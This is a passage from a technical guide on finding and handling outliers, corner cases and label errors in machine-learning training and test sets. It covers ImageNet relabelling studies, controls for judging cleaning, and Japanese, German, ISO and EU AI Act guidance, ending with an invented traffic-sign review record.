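The researchers then trained the full WorldCereal network with different treatments of the flagged data. Removing only the candidates and down-weighting by confidence worked best overall, though noisier regions did better with stronger filtering. Deleting every flagged point did worst on average. A simpler classifier, trained with three random seeds per treatment, gave similar results: filtering out low-confidence points gained 0.7 points, and deleting all flagged points lost 1.1. The study did not include random deletion as a control, so part of that loss may come from having less data.

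The regional gains in the table are probably too high, because the researchers trained the full network only once per treatment and reported the best of eleven treatments. Repeated runs without cleaning gave a noise floor of about 0.8 points. If that is the standard deviation of a run, the best of eleven treatments with no effect would still beat an average baseline by about 1.3 points. The gain in South America is no larger than that, and the gain in Southern Asia is barely larger. With the less strict setting, even the best treatment in South America was 1.0 point worse than no cleaning.

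Most of the gain came from rare crops, such as millet in Southern Asia, where F1 rose by 15 points. This is consistent with Feldman and Zhang's results. Unlike a single ranking of the whole dataset, the method leaves out groups that are too small to score and compares millet only with millet, so a field doesn't get a high score just because few farmers grow the crop.

### The check after cleaning

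To find out whether cleaning helped, the team has to retrain the model and compare results from three training sets: the original, the cleaned one, and a control with as many random images deleted from each class as cleaning removed. If the team down-weighted flagged images instead of deleting them, the control should give the same weights to randomly chosen images. All models should get the same number of training steps, since a smaller dataset otherwise means less training.

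*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) uses this kind of control. It studies a reward model, which learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. It ranks the model's training examples by how much they seem to harm accuracy, removes the worst, and retrains from the same starting point, with random removal as one of the baselines. When 10% of the data was removed, the ranking worked better than other ways of choosing examples, but the gain over training on all the data was not statistically significant.

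A team can also compare two cleaning methods only if both remove the same number of images. In Chen and colleagues' test with 5% corruption, 33% of the images that one version of the cleaner removed were corrupted, compared with 15% for another. The second version's percentage was lower because it removed far more images. When both removed the same number, their precision was practically identical.

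Comparing treatments requires several random seeds because the gains are often small. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 0.5, so a gain of 0.7 could easily be due to chance. With 20 runs each, the standard error is about 0.25. A team that tries many treatments should choose between them on a validation set and use the test set only for the final comparison.

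The cleaning method must not remove images from the test set, because deleting those with high scores would hide the losses the team is looking for. Wrong test labels, on the other hand, can make cleaning look worse than it is. Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, tried to clean data on 870,514 apps. The label records whether an app disappeared from the store, but the model is supposed to predict whether Google removed it for breaking the rules. Deleting the apps flagged by any of three detectors never improved test performance, which fell further as more apps were deleted. However, the test labels have the same flaw, so a model gets credit for predicting voluntary withdrawals. The result therefore can't show whether cleaning made the model better at predicting enforcement. Having people check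 a sample of test labels, chosen without regard to the outlier score, would help to answer that.

Finally, the team should report results for each relevant subgroup, such as night images, wheelchair users or signs behind branches. Suppose a subgroup makes up 2% of the test set and its accuracy falls from 80% to 60% after cleaning. If accuracy on all other images rises by half a point, overall accuracy still rises by about 0.1 points. With only 50 test images in the subgroup, the standard error of its accuracy is about 6 points, so detecting a smaller loss may require more test images. If the subgroup's accuracy is lower than after random deletion for most seeds, the team should restore its deleted images and retrain.

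## Deciding what to do with flagged test data

Unlike deleting training images, deleting test images doesn't change the model, so a higher accuracy afterwards doesn't mean that the model has improved. The network in the 2021 study misclassified 83 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, an accuracy of 99.17%. Suppose a team deletes the 100 images with the highest outlier scores, including 60 that the network misclassified. The remaining 9,900 images contain 23 errors, so accuracy rises to 99.77%. The reported error rate has fallen by 72%, but users will get as many wrong answers as before.

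Deletion can also reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose a second network makes 70 errors, 30 of them on the deleted images. On the full test set it is the better network, with 99.30% accuracy. After the deletion it has 40 errors left and falls behind, with 99.60% against 99.77%, because the test no longer contains the unusual images on which it did better.

Giving flagged images less weight has the same effect as deleting some of them. In the WorldCereal test, down-weighting flagged held-out points raised the scores of nearly all models, even though the models had not changed. Wrong test labels still need to be corrected.

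### Reading the scores of a test set

Before judging single images, a team can score the whole test set against the training set and compare the results with the scores of training images from held-out folds. Without held-out folds, almost any test set would seem unusual by comparison. Both groups should be scored against reference sets of the same size, since nearest neighbours tend to be farther away in a smaller set.

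If both sets come from the same source, about 1% of the test images, or 100 in 10,000, should score above the 99th percentile of the training scores. Departures from this take several forms:

| Pattern in the test scores | What it suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A few isolated high scores | individual defects or single rare valid images | review each image |
| A cluster of similar images with high scores | a gap in the training data | keep the test images and collect similar ones for training |
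| Nearly all scores somewhat higher | the two sets were collected differently | find out which set resembles the inputs in use |

An image's distances to the nearest training image and to the nearest other test image help show whether it is isolated or part of a cluster. Suppose ordinary images are about 1 apart. A blank frame might be 9 from the nearest training image and 8 from the nearest other test image, so nothing in either set resembles it. Forty photographs of wheelchair users might each be 9 from the nearest training image but only 1 from one another, in which case the training set probably lacks wheelchair users.

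A cluster can have causes other than a gap in the training data. It may come from a faulty camera used only for the test recordings, or consist of 40 video frames of one dented sign. The team should look at the pictures and count distinct objects rather than frames. If the gap is real, the team needs to collect new photographs for training, because moving the 40 test photographs into the training set would leave none to measure the improvement with.

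To check for a general shift, the team can compute the AUC between the test scores and the held-out training scores, which should be close to 0.5. With 10,000 test and 60,000 training images, chance rarely moves it by more than 0.01, so an AUC of 0.6 would indicate a real difference. An AUC of 0.5 is weaker evidence that the sets match, because two sets can differ and still have similar distances to the reference data. A more direct check is to train a classifier to tell training images from test images, using equal numbers of each, and test it on images held out from both. If it is right much more than half the time, the sets differ, and the images it is most confident about often show how they differ.

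Test data can differ from training data even when people try to match them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) notes that all models scored lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, although its makers repeated the original collection procedure. If the test images resemble what the finished system will receive, the shift suggests a problem with the training data, and the test set should stay as it is. If the training images are closer to real use, the team needs a better test set. Deleting test images with high outlier scores until the two distributions match would only hide the problem.

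Very low scores are also worth checking, because a test image at almost zero distance from a training image is probably a near-duplicate, which the network may classify correctly because it memorized the training copy. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) mentions a study that found duplicate images in the validation and training sets. If the team is going to retrain anyway, it can remove the training copy and leave the test set unchanged.

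### Label errors and model rankings

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the best-known study of faulty test data, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used datasets for wrong labels. They flagged labels that contradicted a trained model's predictions. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a random sample. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST to 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches.

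Correcting or removing these errors hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models, although later papers, including Fi-ImageNet-1k, cite the study as evidence that correction changes rankings. The large changes appeared only on the 1,428 images for which the workers agreed on a label other than the recorded one. On these images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

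This reversal is less dramatic than it looks. A model can't match both the wrong and the corrected label of an image, so a high score on the wrong labels limits its score on the corrected ones. The flagging model, a ResNet-50, had also suggested every corrected label. This gave similar networks an advantage, which may partly explain ResNet-18's success.

Northcutt and colleagues then asked how common such images would have to be before the overall ranking changed. If they make up a share N of the test set, a model's accuracy is

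accuracy = N · A_C + (1 − N) · A_B

where A_C is its accuracy on the images with corrected labels and A_B its accuracy on the rest. As an invented example, a large network gets 75% of the ordinary images and 40% of the corrected ones right, and a small network gets 72% and 70%. With N = 3%, the large network leads by 74.0% to 71.9%. The two are equal at N = 9.1%, and above that the small one is better. For ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, the researchers found a crossing at about 9%, compared with an actual share of 2.9%.

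Wrong labels can also exaggerate progress. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) collected new labels for ImageNet's validation set and found that recent models had improved substantially less on these than on the original labels.

### All 50,000 ImageNet images again

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes ReImageNet, a new annotation of the entire ImageNet validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set. Seven trained annotators drew boxes around the objects that stood out at first sight. They worked on related classes together and wrote down what each class contained before labelling its images. They could also see suggestions from several models.

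The team had expected to settle the guidelines in advance, but new questions kept coming up, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. It had to revise class definitions and add attributes, including ones for toys and drawings, as it worked.

According to the published counts, 6,036 images (about 12%) had wrong original labels. Of these, 4,150 show an object from a different class on the list, and 1,886 (3.8% of the whole set) show nothing on the list. A third of all images show objects from several classes.

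Volkov and colleagues excluded the 1,886 images without a valid class from the scoring. Readers can use their results to separate the effect of this exclusion from that of the new labels. The first three models in the table are language models that also accept images, and EVA-02 is a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Model | Original labels, all 50,000 images | Original labels, 48,114 images | New labels, 48,114 images |
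|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.32 | 72.54 | 77.64 |
| Qwen3-VL | 69.77 | 70.95 | 77.04 |
| Gemma 4 | 68.33 | 69.48 | 74.87 |
| EVA-02 | 90.73 | 91.33 | 91.38 |

Almost all of EVA-02's gain comes from the exclusion, while most of GPT-5.4's gain comes from the new labels. Among the ten models, the top two and bottom three kept their ranks, but DINOv3 fell from fifth to seventh.

The first two columns also imply that EVA-02 returned the recorded label for about 75% of the images that supposedly show no valid class, and that GPT-5.4 did so for about 40%. One explanation is that ImageNet's labelling mistakes follow patterns, such as giving a fish the name of a similar fish, and that a network trained on ImageNet learns them. Another is that some of these images do show a valid class, as the Fi-ImageNet-1k review found for many images that the annotators had left without one.

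Models score higher under the new labels partly because they get credit for naming any of the classes in an image. The annotators also saw predictions from OpenCLIP, a vision-language model, and this may have biased their labels towards the answers of similar models. The annotators weren't experts on fine distinctions between species, and a second round of checks was still under way when the paper appeared.

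Errors like these spread when people build new test sets from old ones. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 images in ImageNet-V2 and 2,861 of the 50,889 in ImageNet-Sketch have wrong labels. The estimate assumes that when two models agree on an image, they are wrong about as often on the new sets as on ImageNet. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes errors copied in a similar way between language model benchmarks.

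### Hard images and wrong labels

Researchers often build a difficult test set by keeping the images that strong models get wrong. This also selects mislabelled images, because a correct answer to one counts as an error. Guo measured the effect with 66 classifiers and the ReImageNet labels. All 66 were marked wrong on 1,892 of the 50,000 images. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all images by Guo's count. A mislabelled image was therefore more than 12 times as likely as a correctly labelled one to have all 66 classifiers marked wrong. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single class in which no model named anything present, which is the kind of image someone building a difficult test set would want.

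ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built in this way, takes about half of its images from ImageNet. Of those that Guo could match to their originals and that had a clear verdict, 32% had no correct answer among the accepted ones. The effect on measured accuracy depends on how one repairs the labels. Keeping the old labels and adding the new ones raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Accepting only classes that the annotators had found in the image raised it from 64.3% to 65.3%, on the images that show at least one ImageNet class. Under this stricter scoring, the model gained credit for 26% of its former errors but lost credit for 13% of its former successes, where it had named things that weren't in the picture. The first method can only add credit, so a team that uses it will overestimate how much the wrong labels had lowered its model's accuracy.

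Under strict scoring, the ten best models moved by at most two places. Corrections changed the order much more in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, a study of systems that turn questions into database queries. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) took 100 random examples from the BIRD benchmark, corrected 48 of them and ran 16 systems on both versions. One system's score rose from 62% to 81% and its rank from seventh to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order.

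With 100 examples, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, so some of the ranks were already uncertain before the corrections. But sampling alone doesn't explain the change, since the original versions of the 100 examples ranked the systems much as the full benchmark did (correlation 0.85). The corrections also rewrote 19 questions, so the test itself was partly different. Wrong labels also affect a ranking more when the systems' scores are close. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), on programs that identify the meaning of a word in context, notes that a few percent of wrong labels can decide the order of systems less than a point apart.

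### Rules for changing a test set

A team can correct its test set without improving its own results by accident if it works in this order:

1. Write down the rules for exclusion before anyone sees how a model does on the flagged images.
2. Have people review the flagged images and a random sample of low-scoring ones, without showing them any model's answers.
3. Correct wrong labels, accept every valid label where several fit, and exclude only images that have no correct answer.
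4. Keep hard valid images in the test set and also report the results on them separately.
5. Publish the results before and after the changes.

Reviewers have to set the rules for excluding images before they see the results, because otherwise they will find more reasons to exclude the images their model got wrong. For example, a rule might exclude an image only if three readers, working separately, all fail to match it to any class on the list. The predictions of the models under test should not influence the decision either. Kertész used the predictions of ten models to remove 2,471 ImageNet validation images and change 3,565 labels. Before the clean-up, one of the ten, a version of EfficientNet-B2, scored 4.0 points lower than IG-ResNeXt101, a larger model that was not used in the clean-up. On the cleaned images, the EfficientNet-B2 version scored 1.7 points higher. Some of the old labels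 were certainly wrong, but these figures don't show how much of the change comes from correcting errors and how much from fitting the test set to the ten models' predictions.

The random sample is necessary because no flagging method finds every problem. In Northcutt and colleagues' study, experts checked 1,000 ImageNet images that the program had not flagged and found problems with the labels of 16%. About nine in ten images were unflagged, so the unflagged images contained roughly three quarters of all the problems. More than half of the 16% were images that showed both the recorded class and another one. Excluding those, about 7% of the unflagged images had label problems, which is still more than most teams would want to ignore.

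Checking only the labels that a model contradicts also biases the result upwards. Each of these images already counts as an error for that model, so correcting the label can only raise its score. If the model predicts the same wrong label, the image counts as correct and nobody checks it. The search with two classifiers in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* has this bias. An outlier score that doesn't use the classifier avoids it but misses most wrong labels on ordinary images, so the random sample is needed there too.

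"No correct answer" is a narrow category. It doesn't include a dark or half-covered sign that people can still read, even if models often miss it. When the ReImageNet annotators were in doubt, they marked an image "not sure" rather than as containing no class, to avoid discarding valid images. A team can set these uncertain images aside for a second review. If the finished system will receive unreadable inputs (a case also covered in the decision table for training data), the images excluded for having no correct answer belong in a separate test of whether the system rejects them.

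The team should choose the hard subset by looking at the images, for example by listing all signs that are blurred or more than half covered. If it instead collects the images that models get wrong, it has to check every label. Guo checked the labels of 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had misclassified. A group of 36 other models reached 22% accuracy on the full set and 44% on the 444 images that both ReImageNet and the 2020 relabelling confirmed as showing only the labelled class, so the confirmed images were still hard, but less so than the full set.

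Publishing both results also lets readers spot models that have learned the mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found one reward model that agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for its peers. This suggests that the benchmark leaked into its training or that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Making this comparison requires keeping the original labels.

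The MNIST example shows what a fair report might look like. Northcutt and colleagues' crowd workers rejected the labels of 15 test images, agreeing on another digit for 10 and on no label for the other 5. Suppose all 15 are among the 100 highest-scoring images. The team corrects the 10 labels and excludes the other 5 images, which had all counted as errors. The network had predicted the corrected label for 8 of the 10 images and the original, wrong label for 2.

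| What the team reports | Images | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 10,000 | 83 | 99.17% |
| After correction and exclusion | 9,995 | 72 | 99.28% |
| Hard valid images only | 95 | 49 | 48.4% |

The correction adds 0.11 points, whereas deleting all 100 images would have added 0.60. The last row has a standard error of about 5 points because it covers only 95 images, but users can estimate from it how well the network will perform on badly written digits.

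## Recording the review for a quality or safety assessment

Customers, auditors and safety assessors rarely watch a review, so they have to judge it by its records. They usually want to know where a dataset came from, which situations it covers and who decided what to leave out. A corner-case review can provide some of this information. It can also reveal problems, such as a type of traffic sign missing from the training data.

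### Five properties of data in the AIST guideline

The scoring method of Ouyang and colleagues comes from Japanese work on quality assurance. AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023), from the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, cites their 2021 study of surprise adequacy. The guideline is voluntary. It separates the qualities that a machine-learning component should achieve, such as safety and fairness, from internal qualities that developers can check and improve directly. The third edition has nine internal qualities, and five of them concern the data:

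| Property | What the team has to establish | What a corner-case review can add |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency of problem-domain analysis | which situations the system will meet in use | situations that nobody had listed |
| Sufficiency of data design | which combinations of situations need their own data | a reason to split a category, such as clear and half-covered signs |
| Coverage of datasets | enough data, especially test data, for each planned combination | groups of rare valid images with too few examples |
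| Uniformity of datasets | situations occur about as often in the data as in use | very little, because the score doesn't measure how common something is in use |
| Adequacy of data | each item suits the purpose and has a correct label | counts of off-topic, ambiguous and mislabelled images |

The analysis of the problem domain starts with a list of conditions. For a program that forecasts a shop's sales, AIST's guideline lists five kinds of day, five kinds of weather, seven times of day, four seasons and whether there is an event nearby. The guideline gives the number of combinations as 700, but 5 × 5 × 7 × 4 × 2 = 1,400. Few teams could collect enough data for every combination, so the data design may group situations more coarsely, as long as it keeps enough detail where an error would be dangerous.

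AIST also wants the analysis to distinguish situations so unlikely that a system may not have to handle them, such as snow in summer, from those that are rare but do occur, such as snow in Tokyo in spring. An outlier score could rank pictures of both equally high, so the reviewer needs the written analysis to decide whether a picture is a rare valid example.

Coverage and uniformity can conflict. If it snows in Tokyo on one or two days a year, a uniform set of 10,000 images contains about 40 with snow, which may be too few for a car that has to recognise traffic lights in snow. AIST accepts a higher share of snow images in that case. For the sales forecast, keeping the natural share may be better, because extra training on snowy days could make the forecasts for other days worse. The record should state whether the dataset puts coverage or uniformity first, so that an assessor can tell whether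 40 snow images are enough.

### What the guideline requires for outliers

The guideline's rules on outliers fall under adequacy of data and have three levels. At the lowest level, the team writes down in advance its criteria for labelling and for removing outliers, checks whether they suit the actual data, and revises them if they don't. The middle level adds written limits on how much labels may vary and a record of decisions on doubtful labels. The highest adds a second check of removals, either when the team accepts outsourced work or through an audit process arranged beforehand. These three levels correspond to the guideline's lower safety levels. AIST has yet to work out the additional requirements for safety levels 2 to 4, so a team with a highly safety-critical system can't learn from the guideline how thorough its review must be.

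The guideline does not support automatically deleting the highest-scoring images. AIST notes that statistical screening can find unusual data, but that whether to treat them as a meaningful rare case or a bad measurement depends on the problem, the individual data and the priority given to safety or average performance. The section on corner-case techniques lists neuron coverage, surprise adequacy and the 2021 modification by Ouyang and colleagues. It then leaves the team to decide case by case, under its own policy, whether to remove the data or give them special treatment.

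A finding can also become outdated when the functional requirements or the assumed operating environment change, and the guideline requires teams to re-evaluate existing data whenever this happens. For example, an Austrian sign may be off-topic for a system sold only in Germany, but it becomes valid when the manufacturer starts selling in Austria. The record therefore needs to state which version of the domain description the reviewers used.

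AIST published the fourth edition of its *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (*機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン*, 2023) in Japanese on 12 December 2023. In August 2026, the guideline's web page still listed the English version as "to be published". The fourth edition has 14 internal qualities and still requires setting criteria for outlier removal in advance. It also recommends keeping records of quality work at each stage of data preparation as an audit trail.

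Outliers can also create a privacy risk, because a network may memorise them, which can make it easier for an attacker to infer what was in the training data. To reduce the risk, AIST suggests either removing outliers or adding training data close to them, depending on what the system needs. Adding similar data is the better choice for a rare valid example.

AIST's *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* (2022) provides assessment sheets for planning and recording the process, with worked examples.

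### The guidebook from Japan's AI Safety Institute

Japan AISI's *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (version 1.02, 14 May 2026) covers data quality more broadly, from planning and acquisition to decommissioning, and includes an appendix on the fourth edition of the AIST guideline. The English text is the official edition. The accompanying web page, *データ品質マネジメントガイドブック* (2026), also has a checklist.

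The guidebook isn't legally binding, and following it doesn't guarantee conformity with any standard or law. Its main test is whether data are fit for their purpose. Its principles include accepting that errors will occur rather than pursuing perfection, and weighing quality against cost. A team could cite both principles to defend a limited review, but would still have to explain why the limit was reasonable for its system.

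For high-risk uses, Japan AISI recommends particular care with provenance, representativeness, bias, personal data, the evaluation of outputs and auditability. An outlier score helps little with most of these. The camera, date and place of each recording are more useful for provenance. Personal data affect how the team runs the review, since reviewers may see faces and number plates in photographs of traffic signs.

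### Searching for corner cases and deleting them

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) presents the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS's AI Assessment Catalog, written for developers and the assessors who examine their systems. The catalog has six dimensions, including fairness, transparency and reliability. For each dimension, the developer analyses the risks, sets objectives and documents the measures taken to meet them.

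The catalog requires developers to document a search for corner cases, but it limits the term to inputs that the application is meant to process correctly. Definitions based on errors or rarity don't include this condition. A half-covered stop sign is a corner case if the system is supposed to read such signs, but a photograph of a bare wall is not, even if its outlier score is high.

Under the catalog's definition, finding a corner case is a reason to keep it and test on it. A procedure that treats high-scoring images as corner cases and then deletes them conflicts with this definition. Suppose a team finds 50 half-covered signs, lists them as corner cases and removes them from the training and test data. The team has documented a search, but it can no longer use these signs to train or test the network on inputs the system must handle.

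Keeping separate lists in the record largely resolves the conflict. The list of corner cases includes rare valid images and other images that are difficult but readable, along with the model's accuracy on them. Inputs that the system should refuse, such as foreign signs, go into a rejection test. Wrong labels and images that entered the dataset by mistake are data defects, which the team can correct or delete without removing a corner case as the catalog defines it.

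### International standards and the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. DIN, the German standards body, lists Part 2 on data quality measures and Part 3 on management requirements and guidelines. Part 4 describes a process framework, and its European edition (ISO/IEC, 2025) does not specify services, platforms or tools. A team can therefore use an outlier score in this process, but it has to provide its own justification for doing so.

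ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is a specification on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It complements the existing standards on functional safety and on hazards that arise without a component fault. It covers data quality and completeness, testing methods, and the evidence for an assurance argument, which is a structured case that the system is safe enough. A corner-case record can be part of that evidence, and it is more useful if it links its findings to a hazard. For example, it could include the number of half-covered stop signs the network missed, because missing a stop sign is more likely to cause a crash than missing a parking sign.

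Article 10 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets requirements for the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. Providers must also identify gaps in the data and how to address them. Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, gives outlier detection as an example of a data-cleaning method that the provider should describe.

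Deleting unusual images can help meet one of these requirements while making another harder to meet. Removing a mislabelled image of a sign reduces errors in the data, but correcting the label does the same and keeps the image. If the image is correctly labelled but dark, removing it makes the data less complete and possibly less representative. A provider can't justify that deletion under "free of errors", since the image contains no error.

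The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review (July 2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 2 exempts AI in type-approved vehicles from most of the Act, including the direct application of Article 10, although the European Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain vehicle rules. The maker of a traffic-sign reader for cars should therefore look mainly to vehicle regulation and ISO/PAS 8800.

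### A sample record for a traffic-sign dataset

All figures in the following record are invented. The system reads German traffic signs from a car's front camera.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset | version 3.2; 43 classes; 40,000 training images of 1,600 physical signs; 10,000 test images of 400 other signs |
| Intended domain | version 1.4; German signs by day and night in all weather, at least 20 pixels wide; the system must reject foreign signs |
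| Features and score | DINOv3 features scaled to length 1; average distance to the 10 nearest reference images |
| Reference set | all training images except pictures of the same physical sign |
| Check of the score | of 100 artificially blurred images, 83 ranked in the top 5%; of 100 badly cropped ones, only 31 |
| Cut-off, training data | batches of 100 from the top until a batch has at most 3 problems; the six batches had 58, 35, 20, 12, 5 and 2 |
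| Cut-off, test data | top 200, because of the budget; 27 problems in the first hundred and 11 in the second |
| Control samples | 200 random images from the rest of each set |
| Reviewers | two per image, without access to scores or model outputs; a third person settled 61 disagreements |
| Exclusion rules | fixed before anyone saw a model's results on the flagged images |

The reviewers sorted the 1,200 images as follows. "Problems" in the record means the first three rows.

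| Finding | Training, top 600 | Training, random 200 | Test, top 200 | Test, random 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | 48 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Ambiguous or unreadable | 66 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Label error | 18 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Rare valid example | 228 | 9 | 92 | 10 |
| Ordinary image | 240 | 188 | 70 | 188 |

The last part of the record covers the consequences:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Changes to training data | corrected 20 labels; gave 26 ambiguous images a weight of 0.25; deleted 30 off-topic images; used 59 foreign or unreadable signs to train rejection |
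| Changes to test data | corrected 7 labels; accepted two classes for 9 images; moved 24 images without a correct answer to a rejection test |
| Rare valid examples | kept all of them; ordered pictures of 40 more signs behind branches, since the training set has only 9 such signs |
| Effect of cleaning, average of ten runs | 97.8% accuracy with the original training data, 97.9% after cleaning, 97.8% after random deletion and down-weighting |
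| Release model, whole test set | 97.60% before the test corrections, 97.85% after |
| Release model, rare valid test images in the top 200 | 69 of 92 correct (75%) |
| Release model, rejection test | rejected 15 of 24 images |
| Remaining gaps | no snow images; few signs behind branches; score weak on bad cropping; no separate check for label errors; test review stopped early |

An assessor can learn more from the 75% accuracy on these 92 images than from the overall accuracy. Even allowing for the 75% figure's standard error of about 4.5 points, the model is almost certainly much worse on unusual signs. Deleting the images from the test set would have hidden this weakness.

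The 0.1-point gain from cleaning could easily be due to chance if single runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the team shouldn't claim that cleaning improved the model. It can still justify the corrections by saying that the old labels were wrong.

Error rates also need the right denominator. The reviewers found 20 label errors among 800 training images, but this 2.5% rate doesn't apply to the whole dataset because three quarters of those images came from the top of the ranking. The random sample suggests that 1% of the other 39,400 images, or 394, have wrong labels. Adding the 18 errors found at the top gives 412 in 40,000, or about 1.0%. This estimate is rough because the random sample contained only two errors.

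### Why the record can't show that the search was complete

The sample record contains evidence that the search was incomplete. The random training sample had 3 problems in 200 images, which corresponds to about 590 in the 39,400 images outside the top 600. The plausible range is about 120 to 1,700, and even the low end is close to the 132 problems the reviewers found at the top of the ranking.

Finding no problems in a random sample of 200 images wouldn't rule out hundreds in the full dataset. To conclude that the problem rate is probably below 0.1%, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 random images and find no problems. These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every problem they see. If both reviewers confuse the same two signs, the error won't appear in the counts.

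Even a review of all 50,000 images could miss corner cases, because some may not be in the dataset. The intended domain includes snow, but the dataset has no snow images, and ranking the existing images could not have revealed this. The team found the gap by comparing the dataset with the domain description, which may itself have omissions. For example, a temporary sign in an unfamiliar colour could be missing from both because nobody thought of it.

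Retraining can change which images a model gets wrong, so the team has to repeat at least the test on the rare valid images for every release. To make that possible, the team should store the full ranking, each reviewer's verdict before any discussion, and the exact versions of the data, encoder and model.

The wording of the final claim matters because people who never open the tables may rely on it. The team could write: "We reviewed the 600 highest-scoring training images and found 132 problems. We estimate that between 120 and 1,700 remain in the other training images, and we have not tested the system in snow." The claim "We found and removed all corner cases" would be wrong about this dataset, and removing them all would be a mistake under the German catalog's definition of a corner case.
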